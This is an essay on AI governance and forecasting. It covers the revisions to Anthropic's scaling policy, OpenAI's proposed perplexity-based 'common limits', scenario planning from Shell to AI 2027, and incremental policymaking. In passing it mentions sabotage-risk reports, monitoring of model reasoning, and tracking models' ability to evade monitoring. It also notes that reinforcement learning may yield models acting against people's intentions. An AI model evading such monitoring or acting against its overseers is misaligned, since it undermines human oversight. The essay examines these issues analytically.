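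This defence works well for models above the threshold, because a regulator who catches a harmless model can test it and lift the extra duties at modest cost. It works less well for models below the threshold, which might go unexamined. The EU has partly addressed this by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate smaller models that are just as capable. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes. Both arrangements depend on officials noticing the problem and acting on it, which is easier if the law's drafters recorded the rate of efficiency gain they expected.

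### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest-running attempt to base thresholds on capabilities. It began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, though it left the higher levels of safeguards largely undefined.

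Anthropic hoped that these promises would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and lead competitors to adopt similar policies. It also expected each threshold to produce evidence that would persuade governments to act. The first two hopes were largely fulfilled. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and eleven other companies had one by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

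Within a year, Anthropic had trouble following the testing rules. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model. To avoid rushed work, it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

The safety margin was a more important problem. The original policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from the dangerous level. Anthropic couldn't confidently measure this margin with its methods, so it relied on rough predictions. How long the margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. In the policy's footnoted example, computing power and efficiency together grow ninefold a year, so a sixfold margin lasts about ten months (ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years). If progress were twice as fast, it would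 last about five months. A safety margin should therefore last at least as long as the time needed to put the safeguard in place, and planners need to recalculate it whenever the pace of progress changes.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stronger protections, known as ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic did this because it could no longer show that the risk was low. A laboratory trial it later supported didn't settle whether the risk was low.

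Anthropic described the cost as reasonable, so this looks like a sensible precaution even if the risk was small. But about a week before the release, the company had narrowed its security standard. The old wording excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

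### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 it had become hard to judge whether a model had reached another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

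The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it might lower if competitors didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will add to if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections but dropped the promise to pause. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model became a recommendation to the industry.

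In return, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. The company must get an outside review only if a model is powerful enough to automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

By July, four smaller revisions had followed. Version 3.4 defines its thresholds mostly by what people could do with a model, without tying them to particular tests. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use AI in place of specialists who may number only in the hundreds. Version 3.4 suggests comparing such a team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Uplift trials also need a fixed baseline like this.

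Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated AI research if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if overall AI progress ran at double the normal rate and automation was a plausible reason. In the footnote's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

This definition should outlast any particular benchmark, but the warning could come very late. If Anthropic waited to observe the doubling before acting, much of the extra progress would already have happened. The policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling and suggests that earlier, easier thresholds might be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

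### Are binding promises worth making?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped METR design the first policies of this kind in 2023. He now thinks binding promises about future AI are harder to get right than he once believed. Such promises make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing if the people writing them foresee the future well, but otherwise they can force it to spend heavily on measures that barely reduce risk, or keep it from doing something more useful.

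Karnofsky's evidence is his experience inside Anthropic. The goal of making a model hard to trick into helping with weapons was ambitious but achievable, and it led many departments to work together. People widely understood that the next level of model capability would require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach that level within two years, and he saw no way to be ready except by pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time.

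Karnofsky also argues that attaching a severe consequence to a threshold distorts the judgment of whether a model has crossed it. Because declaring a threshold crossed could stop the company's work, there was strong pressure to find that it hadn't been. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. The consequence also depended on the mistaken idea that a single line separates safe models from dangerous ones. In practice, a company may go a long time without being able to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous, and he expects a pause during that time would convince few people.

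Critics reply that a promise matters only when keeping it is inconvenient. A company under commercial pressure can usually find a respectable reason to continue, which is why people wanted binding rules. If the company can relax a rule once it becomes inconvenient, outsiders learn little more from the rule than what the company already intends to do.

Williams and Freund also argue that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, whereas a company that reports high risk and justifies release anyway will cause less alarm. They add that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

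Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version extended it to any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They concluded that it was better for the company to state its limits honestly than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

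Karnofsky's argument is strongest against promises that require a forecast, such as a specific level of security for models that nobody has built. It is much weaker against two commitments that Williams and Freund suggest, a minimum number of staff for the safety goals and board approval before the release of highly capable models. Anthropic could make both without knowing what the next model will do. Critics also have some reason to be suspicious of the rewrite's timing, since the company removed a threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so that threshold can't be the whole explanation.

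### What anchoring explains, and what it doesn't

Anchoring explains little about why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic expected models to improve a great deal when it wrote the 2023 policy, so it used if-then commitments and left the higher levels open. Even if it had foreseen the models of 2026 exactly, it would still have faced competitors that might not stop and a government that hadn't acted.

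Accounts from inside the company differ on which cause was most important. The policy gives competition as the reason. The announcement also mentions a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold. Karnofsky thinks flaws in the original design mattered most and does not consider the poor prospects for regulation new.

Anchoring is a better explanation for the threshold about an entry-level researcher. The threshold used a familiar human job as its measure, which assumes that AI will acquire the skills of that job more or less together. But models developed unevenly. By late 2026 they were solving famous problems in mathematics but still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The question of whether such a model could replace a junior researcher may have no clear answer, which is probably one reason Anthropic found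 its assessments so subjective.

Anthropic's other main error was expecting tests to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. They often didn't. New policies can state in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, a policy could require the safeguard by default if testers can't rule out the capability within 60 days, and set a date for reviewing that requirement. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, and a written rule would make it harder for a company under pressure to decide otherwise.

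### Text prediction as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. At each step, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The average over *N* tokens,

*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*

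is the model's *loss*, and *e*<sup>*L*</sup> is its *perplexity*. Lower values mean better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

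Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear when a model's loss is between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

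A limit on loss, unlike a threshold on computing power, still applies if a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations. It also doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous abilities in advance. But the choice of number is somewhat arbitrary, because nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

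OpenAI's figures also show that the time left before reaching such a limit can shrink quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the way OpenAI measured loss might have produced the sudden change. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

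Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. The one that divides the passage into 130 tokens has a loss of 0.77 per token, while the one that divides it into 180 has a loss of 0.56 and would seem far more advanced. OpenAI staff replied that developers could easily adjust for this, for example by measuring loss per character. Companies would also need to use the same test text, because each currently tests on its own code.

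Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, called the proposal valuable and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

His main objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

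Kaplan also thinks that a company could cheat with almost no downside, by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

The third drawback is that companies might respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then improve very quickly once the limit was lifted.

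Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, he found that capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, particularly if a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

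How useful pretraining loss looks as a measure depends partly on when someone judges it. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. In January 2025 Caputo reported growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but a planner who stopped tracking it then would have been unprepared for the fall in loss a year later. Relying on loss alone because it is falling quickly now could cause planners to miss the next change.

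Kaplan would track loss together with three other measures: the capabilities of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover models like o1 and o3, whose advances loss alone did not capture. But they would also bring back the problem Anthropic had with its own thresholds, since capabilities and research speed are much harder to measure than loss. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside companies, while neither OpenAI essay mentioned outside checks. Both companies have commercial interests, and a limit would affect them differently, so both have reason to want someone else to do the measuring.

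Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, would prefer to cap computing power, partly because companies held back by a limit on finished models would keep finding better algorithms. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If Pachocki's milestone proves as hard to judge as Anthropic's thresholds, companies will either wait much longer than they intended or decide for themselves that they have reached it.

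## Planning with scenarios

People who disagree about when AI will reach a capability can still ask whether a decision would hold up if the capability arrived early, late or not at all. *Scenario planning* does this by testing decisions against several different, internally consistent futures. The French government, RAND and the US military began using it in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

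### From a decision to signposts

Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. It could work through the question in five steps:

1. **Fix the decision.** The ministry lists its options and the period they cover. Over the next five years it could wait, require full screening now, or prepare the law and software now and switch screening on later.
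2. **Choose the uncertainties that matter.** An uncertainty matters if a different answer would change the choice. How much AI helps beginners in a laboratory matters here, but how well it writes novels doesn't.
3. **Build a few consistent futures.** The parts of each future have to fit together. If anyone can hire a robotic laboratory in one of them, the ministry can't also assume that practical skill still keeps beginners out.
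4. **Test every option in every future.** This shows which options do badly, and where.
5. **Name signposts.** A *signpost* is an observable event, named in advance, that shows a planning assumption is failing. One could be a laboratory trial in which a quarter of beginners with AI succeed.

The invented figures below illustrate the fourth step. They combine the cost of the safeguard with the harm it does not prevent, in millions of euros over five years.

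| Option | AI stays near today's level | Steady progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Prepare now, switch on later | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| Full screening now | 50 | 50 | 70 |

No option is best in every future. A ministry could choose by *regret*, the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. The largest regret is 330 for waiting (400 − 70), 50 for full screening (50 − 0) and 40 for preparing (110 − 70). A ministry that wants to avoid a big mistake would therefore prepare. If it instead compared average costs across only the two outer futures, it would choose full screening once it thought rapid progress more likely than not.

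Which option has the smallest maximum regret depends heavily on the futures the planners include. If they add a disaster in which waiting costs 2,000, preparing costs 500 and full screening costs 200, it is full screening. If they keep only the future in which AI stays near today's level, it is waiting.

### Shell before the oil shock

Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's scenario work, described it, including what went wrong, in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). Shell had been using a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would be more of the same. Longer-range studies then suggested that demand for oil would exceed what producing countries were willing to supply.

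The planners' early scenarios were of little use. For Shell's French business, they combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. Managers found nothing in the four resulting scenarios that they could act on. A company-wide set in 1971 had the same problem, although each scenario was consistent and the range was wide.

It helped to separate the uncertain from what Wack called the predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences haven't yet arrived. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect high water within days. For oil, the planners looked at each producing country's interests. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but couldn't usefully spend much more money, so it had little reason to keep raising output. Indonesia needed the money but had limited reserves. No major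 producer had both ample reserves and a need for more cash, so a sharp rise in prices was close to certain, though its timing was uncertain.

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios. Three began with a disruption to supply in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and differed in how companies and governments responded. The other three described what would have to happen for oil supplies to remain sufficient. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required large new oil finds everywhere at once, producers happy to use up their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If the results in four such regions were independent, the chance that all of them would yield enough was 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or less than 1%.

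A planner who expects AI to stay near its present level can do the same exercise. For that to happen, developers would have to stop getting gains from more computing power, from better training methods and from using AI in their own research, all at about the same time. Multiplying three small probabilities would understate the chance of this, because a financial crash or an international agreement could stop all three together.

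Wack thought the presentation had won over many managers, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on it. For 1973 the planners therefore made the disruption their standard expectation. They also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late. Five years was the typical time to bring a new oil facility into service, and 15 years was the time to pay it off. The planners used the phantoms to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Few AI plans contain anything similar. The embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

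### How much the scenarios did for Shell

Wack claimed that Shell was ready for the crisis, though not for its timing. He admitted that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts, which makes it hard to tell how much the scenarios had persuaded them beforehand.

Historians disagree about whether the scenarios influenced Shell. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, reports that Bretton Fosbrook doubts they affected the company's operations and attributes much of Wack's reputation to later self-promotion. Other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. But Turnbull studied Wack's papers and British government archives and concluded that the forecasts did influence Shell and, indirectly, the government's response to the crisis.

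Shell also had an interest in which futures people imagined. Turnbull argues that it used scenarios to discourage governments from nationalising oil. Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that the company used them to answer claims from oil-producing countries and environmentalists that oil was running short. Scenarios from AI companies warrant similar caution, because those companies have a stake in what regulators consider plausible.

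A Harvard Business Review article (2013) defended scenario planning on the grounds that it was never really about predicting the future. That is fair, but it makes success hard to judge, because admirers can count the 1973 oil embargo as a hit and excuse every miss. A better test is whether the scenarios changed people's decisions. Shell's later scenarios did better on that test than its famous ones, according to *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026). The later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant, but senior leaders felt that they were their own.

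### What experiments have found

Imagining futures in detail can make too many of them seem likely. In exercises the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts worked through different ways that events in a country might unfold. Many then assigned probabilities that added up to more than 100%, though only one of the outcomes could happen. Open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters overall, were more prone to this mistake, according to a summary by CXO Advisory.

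Suppose a planner gives slow AI progress a 70% chance and rapid progress 30%. The planner then imagines four different routes to rapid progress and gives each 15%, while leaving slow progress at 70%. The total is now 130%. Dividing each probability by 1.3 brings the total back to 100%, but rapid progress has risen from 30% to 46% only because the planner split it into four routes. This might correct an estimate that was too low or make an accurate one too high.

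Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

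That criticism comes from Phadnis and colleagues, who found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgment, all with students. Two had measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, reports three field experiments with working experts. The experts came to favour an investment more if it did well in a scenario and less if it did badly, but using several scenarios didn't make them more or less confident overall. In workshops with executives, too, confidence held steady while choices often changed, usually towards more flexible options, according to a summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*.

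Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that no longer works. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Those who imagined different futures found it easier to switch, though how much this helped depended on how well they had been doing before.

This evidence supports the claim that scenarios change what people choose, but it doesn't establish that the choices turn out better years later. Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study that linked scenario planning to faster company growth, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to use it. The field experiments also suggest that a planner who reads only one scenario will lean towards whatever does well in it.

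### Three sets of AI futures

Several organizations have written scenarios for AI. The UK's Government Office for Science prepared five futures for 2030 around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The OECD has set out four possible trajectories to 2030. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published ten scenarios and described their common themes in *The closing window for AI governance*.

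| Set | What differs between the futures | Slowest future |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Capability, ownership and access, safety, use, world politics | "AI Disappoints": somewhat better generative AI and narrow tools |
| OECD | Speed of technical progress | Progress stalls |
| CFG | Speed of progress, concentration of power, international cooperation | More gradual progress that still transforms society |

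The UK scenarios are the most varied. In one, highly capable open-source systems carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In another, technology companies control capable but narrower systems that displace workers. Comparing them lets planners see which of their policies depend on how capable the systems are and which depend on who controls them.

The slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", is already out of date on AI capabilities. In it, the leading systems of 2030 are only just moving beyond generative AI and narrow tools, but by late 2026 AI agents were already finishing software projects and proving new theorems. The rest of the scenario is still possible, including disappointed investors and businesses that struggle to use AI. Planners could keep those parts and replace the description of what AI can do.

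The OECD's stall scenario comes closest to assuming that capabilities stay near today's level, but its baseline predates the models of 2026. A planner who uses it now should update it with current models, because a halt in December 2026 would leave far more capable systems in use than a halt a year earlier. Most sets of scenarios should include a stall, because it guards against over-preparation and shows what might happen if people just made fuller use of the systems they already have.

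CFG, by contrast, thinks futures without disruption are unlikely, because current systems could already change labour markets, elections and the balance of power even without further breakthroughs. It expects rapid change in all its scenarios, whatever capabilities they assume. If that is right, governments can act on its main recommendations, including more technical expertise in government and rules that are quicker to revise, without settling how fast AI will improve. But when every scenario leads to the same conclusion, the writers may have put the same assumption into all of them. The Danish study that found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours is a reason to include at least one future in which institutions absorb AI slowly.

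### *AI 2027*, a single detailed scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one story in detail, from the unreliable personal assistants of mid-2025 to AI systems that automate AI research and, by the end of 2027, far surpass people. The story splits only late into two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. A planner can test a decision against this scenario, but a planner who considers no other future is treating it as a forecast.

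Unlike most scenarios, AI 2027 contains many numbers that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each number, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule and 50% meaning half as fast. In February 2026, the overall pace was about 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

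Results varied a lot between predictions. The story predicted that scores on the software test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graders averaged the results by category to get the overall figure. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% in February.

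At 65% of the scenario's pace, its most dramatic events would come only about 11 to 18 months later. The scenario places them in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A five-year plan written in 2026 would have to allow for any of these dates.

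The team's forecasts have changed direction more than once since then. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his expected date from about 2027 to about 2030 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND, 2026). He then moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the forecasts barely changed, and the team said it felt somewhat more confident (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

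Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In February, the same kind of measure had been behind schedule. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

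The forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters also want a pause in AI development, so they have a reason to stress urgency. Still, they revised a published forecast because evidence contradicted their model, which is the kind of response signposts are meant to prompt.

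Scenarios have predicted technology better than politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and it came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, neither of which happened as described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

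Nardo compares only two scenarios, and they share an author, so the sample is small, but the comparison fits Wise's older finding that people predict technologies better than their effects. A planner might therefore take the capabilities in *AI 2027* seriously and write several scenarios for how governments might respond to them.

### Using forecasts to choose the scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to decide which futures to plan for, without optimising around a single date. They define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI similarly, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation.

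They then sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050, so governments should build them now. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI comes soon, and delaying help for displaced workers makes sense only if it comes late. For policies that depend on timing, a plan should state when it assumes AGI will arrive and what would prompt a review.

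The evidence that should prompt action also differs. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should start when a dangerous capability first appears, because waiting until it is widely used would be too late. Help for workers can wait until job losses are measurable, but governments need years to build the system that delivers it. Almost any safeguard needs some lead time.

They are less clear about signposts. In their summary, they ask for explicit triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Later they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. These positions are compatible if a signpost triggers a review by a set date instead of a fixed response. People tend to revise their beliefs too little even when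 they see the evidence. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised Tetlock's more open-minded experts, they changed their beliefs only about 59% as much as their own earlier odds required, and the less open-minded experts only 19% as much.

The RAND report has limits. It mentions that progress could stall but doesn't develop that scenario, so a planner worried about over-preparation will need another source. Language models drafted most of the text in late 2025, with people directing and checking the work. Its table of current capabilities put models well below experts on FrontierMath, a benchmark that models had nearly solved by September 2026. The report's advice doesn't depend on that comparison, but anyone who copies the table into a new plan will start from an outdated baseline.

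### Anchors that scenarios create

Scenarios are supposed to keep people from anchoring on the present, but people can anchor on the scenario instead. A detailed story feels likely because it is easy to picture, although every added detail makes it less likely. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* may start from its dates and adjust too little, as others do from today's chatbots. One remedy is to write a scenario with slower progress in the same detail, with its own companies, laws and failures, before discussing either.

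Planners can also create an anchor by offering a low, a middle and a high case, because readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast and largely ignore the others. Wack disliked scenarios that only put different numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. He reproduced a major oil company's 1978 demand forecast, and actual demand in 1984 was far outside its range. Scenarios that differ in kind are harder to average. For example, there is no obvious midpoint between a future with a few tightly controlled AI systems and one with millions of freely copied ones.

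Scenario planners often avoid giving probabilities, partly to stop people from picking the likeliest future and ignoring the rest. But then a future with a 1% chance may get as much attention as one with a 40% chance. Planners could list rough probabilities before they build the scenarios and again afterwards, with each list including "none of these" and adding up to 100%. If they give a future a much higher probability in the second list, they should be able to name the evidence that changed their minds.

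Anchoring is hardest to notice when every scenario in a set starts from current systems. The UK's slowest scenario had this problem, and a fast scenario can have it too if it includes a more capable chatbot but leaves out the possibility of thousands of agents working together. Wack included a scenario without surprises because managers reject a set in which they recognise nothing, but he warned that such a scenario rarely comes true.

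Planners can strongly favour familiar scenarios, as leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center did. In 2005 the centre's new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many leaders thought commercial flights with people on board were unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios that extended beyond NASA and wrote their own, in which the centre stayed dominant. In 2020 SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

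In their summary of this case, Chermack and colleagues name anchoring as a cause, along with the centre's culture and power structure. The evidence is one insider's interpretation, from a researcher who spent more than three decades at NASA. By that account, the rejected work still led leaders to discuss the centre as a link between NASA and its commercial and international partners, and the centre later formed alliances with industry.

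## Planning by small steps from present evidence

Leaders at the Johnson Space Center wrongly rejected futures that seemed unrealistic to them. But planners who take every imagined future seriously can waste a lot of money and attention. Some scholars therefore recommend the *incremental method*, in which planners act in small, reversible steps and correct course as evidence comes in.

### Muddling through

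The political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote the classic defence of small steps, *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). He imagined an official who has to deal with inflation. In theory, the official could rank every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings. The official could then compare every possible policy, from central control of all prices to no public controls, and pick the best. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. For complex ones, nobody has the information or the time, and people often don't know how much unemployment they would accept for lower inflation until they face a specific choice.

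Real officials aim for something simpler, such as steady prices. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose one, and expect to return to the problem later. Past steps give them a fair idea of what a similar step will do, and they can correct mistakes while they are still small. People can also agree on a step for different reasons. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance, which American liberals and conservatives both wanted to extend.

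Officials who plan by small steps ignore many possible consequences. Lindblom's answer, as *Assessing incrementalism* explains, was that every important interest has a watchdog that will complain if a policy neglects it. This is less reassuring for future AI risks, because people who might die in an engineered epidemic don't know who they are and so can't organise and complain as translators who are losing work can.

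Lindblom admitted that officials could miss an excellent policy because no series of small steps led to it. In 1964 the political scientist Yehezkel Dror added that small steps work only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. With AI, the problem or the means often changes substantially. For example, when models went from writing text to running code and using computers, a slightly better text filter was no longer a sensible next step.

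### Is it wasteful to worry about speculative technology?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different case for concentrating on the present in *If and Then* (2007), which criticised the ethics of nanotechnology, where people were debating immortality and machines that read minds. He noticed that people in these debates repeatedly began with "if this ever became possible" and, by the end of the sentence, treated the possibility as a certainty that demands attention now. It is reasonable to say, for example, that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is complicit in murder.

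Nordmann's main practical point was that ethical concern is scarce. A committee that spends its year on immortality has less time for the toxicity of particles already in use. Shafiabady argues similarly in *8 myths that are sabotaging modern AI governance* that policymakers should concentrate on AI systems that already influence hiring, credit and public benefits, and worry less about hypothetical ones. The harms from existing systems do deserve attention. But she also states that AI can't replace expert judgment. This is a claim about capabilities, so a regulator would need to note when it was made and recheck it later.

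The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that people should direct their attention where it does the most good, rather than argue about how much to speculate. An unlikely event can deserve more attention than a likely one if the stakes are high enough. For instance, a 1% chance of losing €10 billion is worse on average than a 50% chance of losing €100 million. She also argued that if ethicists waited for technologies to become likely, scientists would have no guidance while deciding what to develop. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation lets people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

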